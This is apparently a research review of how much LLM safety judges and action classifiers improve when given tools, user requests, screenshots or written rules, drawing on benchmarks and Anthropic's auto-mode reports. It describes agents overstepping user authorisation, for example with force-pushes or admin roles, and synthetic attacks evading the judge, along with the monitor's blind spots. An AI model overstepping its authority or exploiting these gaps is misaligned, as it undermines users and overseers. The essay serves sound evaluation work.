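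An experimenter can let the judge inspect the environment instead of choosing which facts to supply. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without tools on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks, which covered web searches, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed each run so that the judge could examine the files, tables or documents as the agent had left them. The judge had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, not whether it had acted safely, and an agent can complete a task but cause harm on the way.

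In one task, the agent had to move an image to the right side of a slide. The record listed clicks and a drag between two points on the screen. A judge without tools had to infer from those coordinates whether the image had moved, but a judge with tools could open the slide and see that the image was on the right.

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 score across all the tasks from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Shi and colleagues tested four more models on three of the seven task types. The table gives the F1 scores, in per cent, without and with tools.

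| Judge | Broad web search | Files | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 61 → 66 | 60 → 68 | 45 → 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64 → 72 | 60 → 73 | 58 → 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 69 → 73 | 77 → 79 | 78 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 → 70 | 70 → 63 | 76 → 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67 → 72 | 58 → 62 | 70 → 80 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64 → 72 | 60 → 63 | 40 → 80 |

Scores rose in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on files. The largest gains were on presentations, where it is hard to tell the result from a list of clicks, but that set has only 42 runs, so its scores are imprecise.

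A judge with tools has access to the environment, but it also uses more computation because it works through many rounds of inspection and reasoning. Extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least for judges that already had tools. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium added 3.6 points, raising it to high lost 2.2 of them, and turning on DeepSeek's reasoning made almost no difference. Giving DeepSeek more rounds of interaction improved its scores on the task types tested, but each round adds both facts and computation. Shi and colleagues didn't give the judges without tools a larger reasoning budget, which would have been a more direct test.

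The instructions changed too. For office tasks, the prompt without tools told the judge to look for any errors in the run, while the prompt with tools told it to judge the end result and accept a run that met its main goal despite some issues. The second prompt could make a judge more lenient regardless of what it found with the tools. With tools, GPT-5-mini accepted 71% of successful presentation runs, up from 33%, but its acceptance of failed runs rose only from 14% to 16%. Leniency alone would have raised acceptance of failed runs by more, so the judge did get better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

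The results are more mixed for DeepSeek on web searches that required several steps of reasoning. Its acceptance rate rose from 51% to 83% for correct items, but also from 21% to 36% for incorrect ones. The gap between the two rates grew from 30 to 47 points, so DeepSeek got better at telling correct items from incorrect ones here too, but part of the 19-point rise in F1 came from accepting more items overall.

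New facts are therefore the most likely source of most of the gain, though the experiment doesn't prove it. A cleaner test would give a judge without tools the same instructions and whatever the judge with tools found. That would also separate the value of the facts from the skill of finding them. Skill and software clearly matter, because GPT-5-mini scored 61 on broad web searches without tools but only 51 when Shi and colleagues ran it with tools in a different agent framework.

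Many errors remained even when the judge had access to the facts. DeepSeek with tools still accepted 49% of the failed file runs. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of its errors on files to misreading what the tools returned, 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence, and only about 7% to using the wrong tool or not using one that was needed. By their account, when the judge erred, it had usually found relevant evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

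Some of those errors are debatable. One task was to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, and the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge confirmed this, considered both readings of "all", and decided that the agent's reading was defensible, but the reference label required every copy to move. A clearer rule might have corrected that verdict, but more inspection could not have.

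### Screenshots and the agent's intentions

Adding environment state can also change verdicts without making it clear whether they are more accurate. *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gave computer-using agents 492 risky tasks, such as those involving phishing emails or dangerous system commands. GPT-4o judged from the agent's written response at each step whether the agent intended to do something risky. In a further test, the judge also saw a screenshot of the agent's screen.

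Yang and colleagues ran this test with three versions of the judge's prompt, on runs by two agents based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the screenshot changed the share of runs the judge called unsafe by at most 1.5 percentage points, and they conclude that it generally makes little difference. But some categories had larger changes, in opposite directions. For the Claude agent, under the prompt with the most guidance, the share rose from 64% to 100% for office software and fell from 70% to 44% for files that contained harmful instructions.

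Because the instructions stayed the same, those changes must come from the screenshots or from chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that office programs are complex enough that the judge needs the screenshots. That is plausible, but a judge that flags every run may just have become more suspicious. The test had no matching safe runs and no independent labels of the agents' intent, so it can't show whether the screenshots made the verdicts more accurate.

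The same test also varied whether the judge considered the agent's intention, rather than the user's. With one prompt, the judge assessed only whether the agent seemed unaware of a risk, and with the other it also assessed whether the agent meant to carry out the risky action. For files with harmful instructions, leaving out intention raised the share of the GPT-4o agent's runs judged unsafe from 70% to 95%. In one example, an agent opened a note that it had been asked to act on. The judge called this step unsafe when it considered only awareness, but safe when it also considered intention, because opening a file isn't the same as carrying out what it contains. The judge had the same facts about the run both times, so the difference came from the definition of "unsafe" in its instructions.

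## What changes when the judge knows what the user asked for?

A judge that sees the user's request can approve risky-looking actions that the user wanted, but it can also mistake a vague request for permission. Anthropic found both effects in Claude Code's auto mode, where an action judge replaces the user's approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

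### What the judge in Claude Code sees

In its original description of auto mode, Anthropic calls the judge a transcript classifier and says it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier judges an action before it runs and sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose because the agent could use it to argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It also removes tool results because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

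If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, a judge that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against hidden instructions, but it is unclear how much protection restricting the judge's view adds. In Anthropic's August 2026 account of a test by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission check at all.

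Under the judge's prompt, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion.

The judge works in two steps. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the judge rereads the same material and reasons before it rules. Anthropic tested both steps on three sets of actions. The smallest contains 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Either an employee denied the action during the session or a later review flagged it.

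| Test set | What the rate measures | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic staff's sessions | Safe actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Unsafe actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Unsafe actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Only the final instruction differs between the filter and the reasoning step, so the judge has the same facts in both. The miss rate on overeager actions is about 10 percentage points higher after the reasoning step than after the filter. More than half of the final misses were actions that the filter had flagged and the judge then cleared after reasoning. But the filter also blocked about 21 times as many safe actions as the judge did after reasoning, so its lower miss rate doesn't show that it was better at recognizing consent.

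### Taking the request away

Anthropic also tested the judge on the overeager actions with three different sets of information. A judge that saw only tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A judge that saw the user's messages and the tool calls did worse when it also saw the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic reports only the direction of these differences, not error rates, so readers outside the company can't tell how large they were.

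As in the folder example, a cautious judge that can't see the request blocks both wanted and unwanted deletions, so its low miss rate doesn't necessarily reflect better judgement. Adding the user's messages let the judge approve requested actions, but it could also mistake something in those messages for consent.

The fullest view's worse performance is harder to explain because Anthropic added two kinds of material at once. Tool results contain facts about the environment, such as who owns a job, while the agent's prose contains its own account of what it is doing. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence on the verdict. If the framing caused most of the decline, tool results alone might have helped. An experiment that added each separately, alongside a placebo, could show whether they do.

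### Nine misses out of 52

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so the published rates may be averages over several runs, which makes this interval approximate.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the judge accepted this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of a shared project. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the judge treated that approval as covering the next action too.

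These errors look like weak judgement. The judge had the user's words, and its prompt defined anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so it didn't need to know what the user privately wanted. The user hadn't mentioned a force-push, so the judge should have blocked it, and a careful person with the same information could have worked that out. Anthropic attributes the errors to the judge finding something that resembles approval without checking how much it covers. That could be either a use failure or a capability deficit.

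But the judge may also have lacked information about what the user consented to. One user who says "clean up the PR" may expect a force-push because their team always tidies up that way, while another would be appalled by it. A judge can't distinguish these users if it sees only their words. The labels in Anthropic's test set partly depend on this difference, because some of them record an employee's decision to deny the action.

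Whether the misses are errors of judgement or come from missing information depends on the standard for a correct verdict. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) quotes a rule from the American Law Institute's 1958 summary of agency law, the law on people who act on behalf of others. Under that rule, someone who should realise that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. If a rule like this is the standard, the ambiguity is enough to decide the case, and the judge can see it. The misses are therefore errors of judgement by auto mode's written default. But some of them come from missing information if the standard is what users wanted, and a judge that applied the default perfectly would still block some force-pushes that users would have welcomed.

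Anthropic reports that it tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This could happen if the judge couldn't see what users wanted, since stricter wording would then reduce misses only by adding false alarms. It could also happen if the judge had the text it needed but couldn't tell adequate consent from inadequate consent.

Sometimes a judge needs the tool results to tell whether the user consented to an action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* calls an action "licensed" if every assumption behind it reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object: the agent's observations settle it, the user resolves it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone. If a complete search shows that the user has only one job, then "cancel my job" licenses cancelling that job. The judge in auto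 mode never sees the search results, so it may lack a fact it needs to judge consent even when the user's message is clear enough.

It would help to test these explanations by writing two versions of each missed case, one stating that the user had agreed to the force-push and the other stating that the user hadn't. It would also help to ask the judge directly whether the original messages gave consent. Anthropic hasn't reported either test. The closest result is from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tested agents rather than judges. Removing the statement of consent from the prompt raised the rate of overeager actions by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of three models. A judge might respond differently to explicit wording about consent.

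### What changed by August

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic the ones that got past the judge. By August 2026, Anthropic had responded by giving the judge the repository's status and visibility, along with rules about where sensitive data may go. Apollo Research then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

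Anthropic added facts and rules at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each. The improvement also doesn't show whether the judge has become better at recognising consent. Anthropic's August account gives no new error rate for the 52 overeager actions and doesn't name the model the judge was using by then.

In one case, a user asked the agent for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The judge caught the mismatch. Without the request, the command would have been weak evidence of danger, because an administrator may have good reason to assign that role.

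### People who had the command in front of them

Anthropic also compared the judge with people. Through a research vendor, it recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

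| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Missing information can't explain most of that difference, because the danger was in the text that the testers had to approve. Their attention also seems to have declined. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of the decline could be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

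The testers also had less reason to be careful than most users, since none of the code was theirs. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts too, while rejecting 39% of the agent's plans. This contrast suggests that people scrutinise some requests much more closely than others, although plans also offer more to disagree with.

Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for auto mode or the testers in these sessions, so the study doesn't show how well either could tell dangerous commands from safe ones. The testers mostly weren't examining each case, which illustrates why human failure is weak evidence that information was missing.

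Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded both the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

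### When the request leaves the target open

The first independent test of auto mode used requests whose limits were easy to misread. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for four routine jobs: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They called the benchmark AmPermBench and varied the prompts in three ways:

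| Axis | Levels | Clearest or safest version | Vaguest or riskiest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 4 | "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a" | "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" |
| Blast radius | 4 | One named target | A range that also matches things the user may not touch |
| Risk level | 2 | A development system | A shared production system |

Fixed rules based on the ticket number, owner and system determined which targets the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus then labelled each action by comparing it with the authorised targets, and a person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44.

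Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions (confidence interval 74% to 87%) and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier, so they aren't evidence of how well it judges. On the other 160, the classifier's false-negative rate was 70.3% and its false-positive rate was 31.9%.

Overall, the classifier was no more likely to block an unsafe action than a safe one. It blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed (30%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%). The results varied somewhat by task. Among job cancellations, it blocked 15 of 30 unsafe actions and 6 of 17 safe ones, which suggests a little ability to tell them apart, though the numbers are small. On branches, it blocked 5 of 22 unsafe actions and 2 of 10 safe ones.

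Ji and colleagues point out that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured overeager actions that had occurred in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately places authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other.

Clearer requests had no consistent effect on the misses, though they should have reduced them if the misses happened because users hadn't been specific enough. The false-negative rate was 81% for the most explicit wording, 73% for the next level and 88% for the vaguest. This comparison is close to a context ablation for intent information, because the authorised targets stayed the same while the wording changed. But the rates cover all 253 actions, and Ji and colleagues draw no conclusion from them because the benchmark wasn't large enough to test each axis.

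The production setting affected verdicts more clearly, but it led the classifier to block more safe actions as well as more unsafe ones. The classifier blocked 25% of unsafe actions in production, up from 12% on development systems, and 35% of safe actions, up from 9%. It also missed more unsafe actions when the request named one target (94%) than when it covered a wide range (78%). Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation without checking whether the user authorised each target, though they note that differences in the mix of tasks explain part of the gap.

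Some of these errors probably come from missing information about the environment. Suppose the user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and two jobs have that number in their names, one of which belongs to the user. The request specifies whose job to cancel, but only the job list shows who owns each one, and the classifier isn't given the list. Ji and colleagues likewise write that checking authorisation properly would require reasoning about the environment's state. But if the user had named job-dev-4812-a and the agent had cancelled job-dev-4812-s, the classifier's input would show the mismatch, and a miss would have to come from weak judgement. The published results don't separate misses caused by missing information from those caused by weak judgement.

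*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents go beyond what the user intended. Its requests are based on the four facts that a US government standard for access control requires for an authorisation decision: who is acting, what they want to do, to which object, and in what environment. The benchmark keeps the agent's identity fixed and varies how clear the other three are, using 2,208 prompts for 69 tasks. Across five combinations of agent and model, agents went beyond the user's intent in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted. Vagueness about the object was the main reason they changed the wrong thing. The study doesn't test a judge, but it suggests that a judge needs to know which object the user meant at least as much as what the user wanted done.

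### Crossing the request with the effects of a command

Wu and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that vary the information the judge gets about both the user's task and the environment. In each of their 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, which secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The judge received either the command alone or the full dialogue, with or without a report of what the command had done in a trial run.

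| Judge sees | Harmful outcomes, no report | Safe twins blocked, no report | Harmful outcomes, with report | Safe twins blocked, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the judge didn't have the report, giving it the dialogue reduced harm but led it to block more of the safe twins. The request itself can't have helped the judge tell the twins apart, because it was identical in both. But the dialogue also includes shortened tool outputs, so the judge may have seen the harmful lines if the agent had opened the tool's code before running it.

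With the report, the judge did slightly better when it saw only the command than when it also saw the user's request. The difference in harm is about seven tasks, and Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so it may be due to chance. A request such as "deploy the project by running ./tool" may also have made the tool's side effects look authorised.

This experiment couldn't have shown much benefit from telling the judge what the user asked for. No user in these tasks wants the file destroyed, so a judge can rule correctly from the action's effects alone. Measuring the benefit would require pairing tasks where the user asked for the deletion with tasks where the user didn't.

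Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, but with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's own judge. With auto mode's usual view, which includes the user's request, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When they replaced the built-in check with their own, which uses the same model but adds the report, the figure fell to 6.9%. For this kind of hidden harm, seeing the user's request did not make up for missing information about what the command would do.

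### Two studies of conversation

Two further studies concern models that judge whether a request or an answer in a chatbot conversation is safe. They vary facts about the user and the situation more directly than most work on agents does, but their figures don't apply to models that judge agent actions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page describes a set of 450 harmful-looking requests, each paired with one context that makes it safe and one that makes it unsafe. About 21 people labelled each of the 900 combinations, and the majority verdict counted as correct. Seven language models, all long since replaced by newer ones, agreed with the majority on 78% to 89% of the items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, slightly below its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

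If the majority's labels differed within every pair, a judge that couldn't see the contexts would be right about half the time. Scores near 80% or 90% would then mean the models made good use of the context. But the published summary doesn't include the models' scores without context or the number of pairs whose labels differed, so it's unclear how much the context helped.

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Safe for Whom?* (2026), compared safety verdicts with and without context about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money, then had OpenAI's o3 rate each answer's safety from 1 to 7. In one condition o3 rated the answer for a generic user, and in the other it also saw a profile of a particular user. One question was about getting in shape for a big event. Advice to eat fewer calories may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner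 but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

The table shows the average ratings across the three models' answers.

| Topic | No profile | Low-vulnerability user | Medium-vulnerability user | High-vulnerability user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money | 4.8 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The answers were the same in every column, so the changes come from what the judge saw. The profiles for different users had the same 14 fields, so the low-vulnerability profile serves as a control for the extra text. That profile raised the ratings. It should have lowered them too if a longer prompt alone had made the judge more suspicious, so the judge was evidently responding to what the profiles contained.

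It is less certain whether the judge's ratings became more accurate. Kempermann and colleagues didn't compare them with experts' ratings, and a judge that marks down any answer given to a vulnerable person would produce a similar pattern. Showing the judge a carefully adapted answer and a careless one, both for the same vulnerable user, would test whether it can tell them apart.

A second experiment added up to five facts about the user to the question, so the answering model could use them. Ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to nearly 4, but remained about a point below the ratings the judge gave when it had no profile. People said they would mention mostly the same facts that professionals considered important, so poor choices about what to disclose don't explain the remaining gap.

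## What changes when the judge is given the rules?

Written rules seem to help a judge most when it couldn't have inferred them, and least when they contradict what it learned in training. Most of the evidence comes from judges of chatbot messages. The closest test on agent actions compares specific rules with vaguer ones but has no condition without rules.

### Thirteen judges of chatbot messages

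In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges on requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, but not on agents' actions. Ten were general models, from Tiny Aya (3 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three were specially trained to tell safe content from unsafe. The newest judge dates from March 2026.

The researchers treat a verdict as the product of two steps:

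$$\text{verdict} = g(h(x),\ s)$$

Here $x$ is the message, $h$ is the judge's reading of it (the kind and severity of harm it touches on), $s$ is the safety definition, and $g$ applies the definition to that reading. A missing fact about the message causes errors in the reading, while a missing or ignored rule causes errors in applying the definition. Alloula and colleagues varied the facts and the rules separately, keeping the judges and messages the same.

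They used two main collections. NovelPrompts has 194 English requests, each of which depends on a word or event from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ended. MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which require local knowledge. Annotators recorded which of five kinds of harm each message involved (misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual abuse, or violence and hate) and how severe it was, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a new definition without relabelling the messages. They repeated the tests of altered rules on 1,000 items from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark of replies to harmful requests.

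### Explaining an unfamiliar word

In the missing-facts test, each judge saw a request alone, with a short explanation of its unfamiliar term, or with an explanation from another request. One explanation reads "Bombakhalas: Something that is crazy and like it's about to finish".

On NovelPrompts, the right explanation raised the judges' F1 score by an average of 0.06, or about a tenth. It made Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command A competitive with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The shuffled explanations, used as a placebo, made no notable difference.

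Giving judges the meaning of the word corrected some errors, while unrelated text of the same kind corrected none, and weaker judges that had the meaning could keep up with stronger ones. Missing information should produce this pattern. Slang is general knowledge, so a model trained later might not need the explanation. But a judge trained before a word existed can't reliably work out its meaning. It can sometimes guess from the rest of the sentence, which may be one reason the best F1 score without explanations was still about 67%.

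The judges varied a good deal around the average. OpenAI's gpt-oss gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations than without. The set has only 61 unsafe requests, so a few different verdicts change the score noticeably, even averaged over five runs per judge.

On MultilingualPrompts, the explanations did not consistently help the judges. Alloula and colleagues think this is because most of the judges already knew the regional terms. Word counts support this: about 25% of the words in NovelPrompts were absent from a large collection of web text that stood in for the judges' training data, compared with about 3% in MultilingualPrompts. Judges also changed their verdicts about twice as often on NovelPrompts as on MultilingualPrompts.

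The same flat result could appear if judges lacked the regional facts and ignored the explanations. Asking each judge beforehand what a term means would show whether it lacked those facts, and the researchers suggest a similar check as an improvement on word counts.

A judge may also be right to keep its verdict after reading an explanation. "Learn Chinese" is a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, implying that they'll end up playing in China. One request was a question about whether the spread of the phrase meant that everyone would soon be speaking Chinese. No judge changed its verdict after reading what the phrase meant, but the question looks harmless whether the phrase is taken literally or as a taunt.

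### Removing and rewriting the definition

The second set of tests varied the rules:

| Definition in the prompt | What counts as unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | The judge decides |
| Standard | Severe content in any of the five categories |
| Altered, first version | As standard, but any mention of sexual content is unsafe and any mention of self-harm is safe |
| Altered, second version | Any mention of the five categories, even neutral information |
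| Ball sports | Any mention of a ball sport, and nothing else |

Removing the standard definition changed accuracy by at most about 0.02, and accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher without it. The definition was probably redundant for most judges because it resembles the policies that AI companies already train their models on. Even the accuracy of a judge that follows its instructions carefully would therefore have changed little, so this result doesn't show that judges ignore definitions.

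The altered definitions are a better test because they change which verdicts are correct. Under the second version, for example, "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" becomes unsafe. On MultilingualPrompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average (roughly 39), although more than 15% (at least 117) should have changed under the new definitions. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

The ball-sports rule tested whether judges could follow an unfamiliar definition at all. Most could, scoring above 95% on a synthetic set of 240 chatbot replies about ball sports, other sports and school subjects. The researchers then applied the same rule to MultilingualPrompts, where no message mentions a ball sport, so every message counts as safe, including those that are harmful by ordinary standards. Most judges still answered correctly, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models got between 15% and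 45% wrong. Llama Guard and Nemotron, two of the three specialised judges, also did poorly. The third, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained further to label content according to policies.

So most judges can apply a strange rule that has nothing to do with their training. They have much more trouble with a rule that tells them to treat as safe something they learned to treat as dangerous, or the reverse.

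### The same rule under another name

In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety from the prompt. They kept the five categories and the rule for which messages belonged in which class.

The judges did about as well as before with the standard definition. With the altered definitions, they adapted more than twice as much and were more accurate, but they still did not make all the required changes.

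The errors that renaming repaired were most likely use failures, in which the judge's trained sense of what "unsafe" means overrode the definition in the prompt. Missing norm information can't explain them, because the rule was in the prompt both before and after the renaming. Inability can't easily explain them either, since the same judge applied the same rule to the same message once the answer had a neutral name.

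The argument covers only the errors that disappeared when the judge was given the rules. Some of the remaining errors could happen because the judge lacks the ability to get them right, as when it misjudges how severe a Korean message is. Others could come from habits that the content triggers, whatever the classes are called.

Renaming the classes may also have made the instructions clearer. "Safe" has an ordinary meaning, so a judge that reads "any mention of self-harm is safe" could apply either that meaning or the stated rule, and renaming removes the ordinary meaning. If so, the original prompt was ambiguous, and some of the errors came from poor norm information. I find this only partly convincing as an objection to the use-failure diagnosis, because the prompt spelled out which messages counted as safe, and a competent reader would have known which standard to apply.

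The renamed judge could also have been less stable, changing more verdicts of every kind and getting some right by chance. The rise in accuracy and the equal performance under the standard definition are evidence against this. A more precise measure would compare how often a judge changes its verdict in cases where the two definitions disagree and in cases where they agree.

Alloula and colleagues suggest that the specialised judges' resistance to new definitions may also be deliberate, since a developer might not want a judge that anyone can persuade to change its definition of danger. In that case, the verdicts are errors under the operator's rule but not under the developer's. The researchers warn that a more adaptable judge is also more exposed to false or irrelevant information.

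Judges that adapted to one altered definition tended to adapt to the other (correlations of 0.55 to 0.65), but adaptability had no reliable relationship with accuracy. GPT-5.2 was among the most adaptable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. This suggests that a judge's failure to adapt is more likely a trained habit than a lack of skill. Alloula and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Weng, Feng and Xie in which some of the four judges tested did follow a simple change from a strict definition to a lenient one.

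### Taking out the rule that was broken

Many operators write rules that no judge could guess, such as a list of topics that a company's chatbot must avoid. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested what happens when such rules are removed. They used DynaBench, a benchmark that pairs each item with about 14 rules on average and as many as 91. The judges were Qwen3-4B, with and without extended reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply rules that its operator supplies.

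Each judge ruled with the full list of rules, with no list, and with a list missing only the rule the agent had broken. Removing that rule changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe, so the versions with and without it form a matched pair that differs in a rule rather than a fact about the case.

| Judge | F1, full list | F1, no list | Verdict changes to safe without the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
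| Qwen3-4B | 27% | Under 6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 55% | Under 6% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 57% | Under 6% | 36% |

Without any rules, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points because the judges passed nearly everything. Removing the standard definition in the earlier experiment had not lowered accuracy, probably because the judges already knew that definition, whereas they had no way of knowing what was on these lists of rules. A judge that sees an empty list is arguably right to find no violation, so the fall shows that the judges lacked necessary information but is little evidence about their skill.

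Removing a single rule tests whether the judge was relying on that rule. DynaGuard's verdict changed in only 36% of cases, which suggests that it often flags items for reasons other than the rule they break. Li and colleagues conclude that its special training weakened its ability to reason about rules. But DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the other model, and the test didn't include an ordinary model of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

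If the percentages include items that a judge had already passed with the full list, lenient judges will score higher. Qwen3-4B may be one of them, since its low F1 score suggests that it missed many violations. Another rule on a long list might also cover the same item, and the judge would then be right to keep flagging it.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules in a second benchmark, GuardSet-X. The order of the rules doesn't affect whether someone broke one, so a good judge should ignore it. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-4B's accuracy barely changed (77.3% to 77.7%), although about one verdict in ten still varied with the order. The judges had every rule in every version, so missing information can't explain these changes.

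These results suggest that training might help. Li and colleagues trained their own judge, also called LPG, on examples that never repeated the same list of rules, so that it couldn't learn to rely on their order or wording. It scored 96.9% on GuardSet-X, but on a harder version of DynaBench with shuffled lists and missing rules, it scored 72.2%, against 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B.

### From messages to actions

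Some of this probably carries over to action judges, because companies use the same general models for both jobs. A judge that habitually blocks any command containing `rm -rf` could then keep doing so even when the policy expressly permits the deletion.

But the size of the effect could be different. AI companies train their models heavily on self-harm, hate and sexual content. A rule that reports must stay on the server for seven years is more like the ball-sports rule, which most judges followed without difficulty. Action judges might therefore follow a firm's own rules better than the figures for chatbot messages suggest. They also have to determine whether a rule applies. A judge can interpret the seven-year rule correctly and still reach the wrong verdict on the folder because it lacks the age of the reports.

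The closest test on agent actions comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave language models the record of a task so far, a proposed action and some rules, and asked whether the action, or a later one, would be risky. The tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of digital workflows, and IS-Bench, a benchmark of household tasks in a simulated environment. The model and the labels stayed the same while the rules varied:

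| Rules supplied | Source | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The rules for the task itself | Both benchmarks |
| Derived | Constraints extracted from a separate set of training tasks | Both benchmarks |
| Generic | General advice on household safety | IS-Bench only |

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to publish a report. The full rules might allow only a summary with personal details removed, while a derived rule might say to redact restricted fields before any outside release. A judge with the derived rule has fairly good guidance on what to check, but may lack the information that this report has to be a summary.

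Giving the models the full rules could increase the share of risky actions they caught and how often they identified a rule that the action broke. On IS-Bench, the models tended to miss more risks with derived or generic rules, even when their overall accuracy was high. Most actions being harmless makes high accuracy easy to reach. In Zhao and colleagues' graphs of these comparisons, the pattern varies by model and by how far ahead the model has to predict.

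When Qwen3.5-27B judged the immediate action on HarnessAudit, it caught the highest share of risks with the full rules. Its accuracy and its share of correct alarms were also highest with the full rules, so it wasn't just flagging more readily. Some of its errors with the derived rules therefore seem to come from missing information about the norms. The measure of whether a model named the right rule is weaker evidence, because a model can hardly name a rule it hasn't seen.

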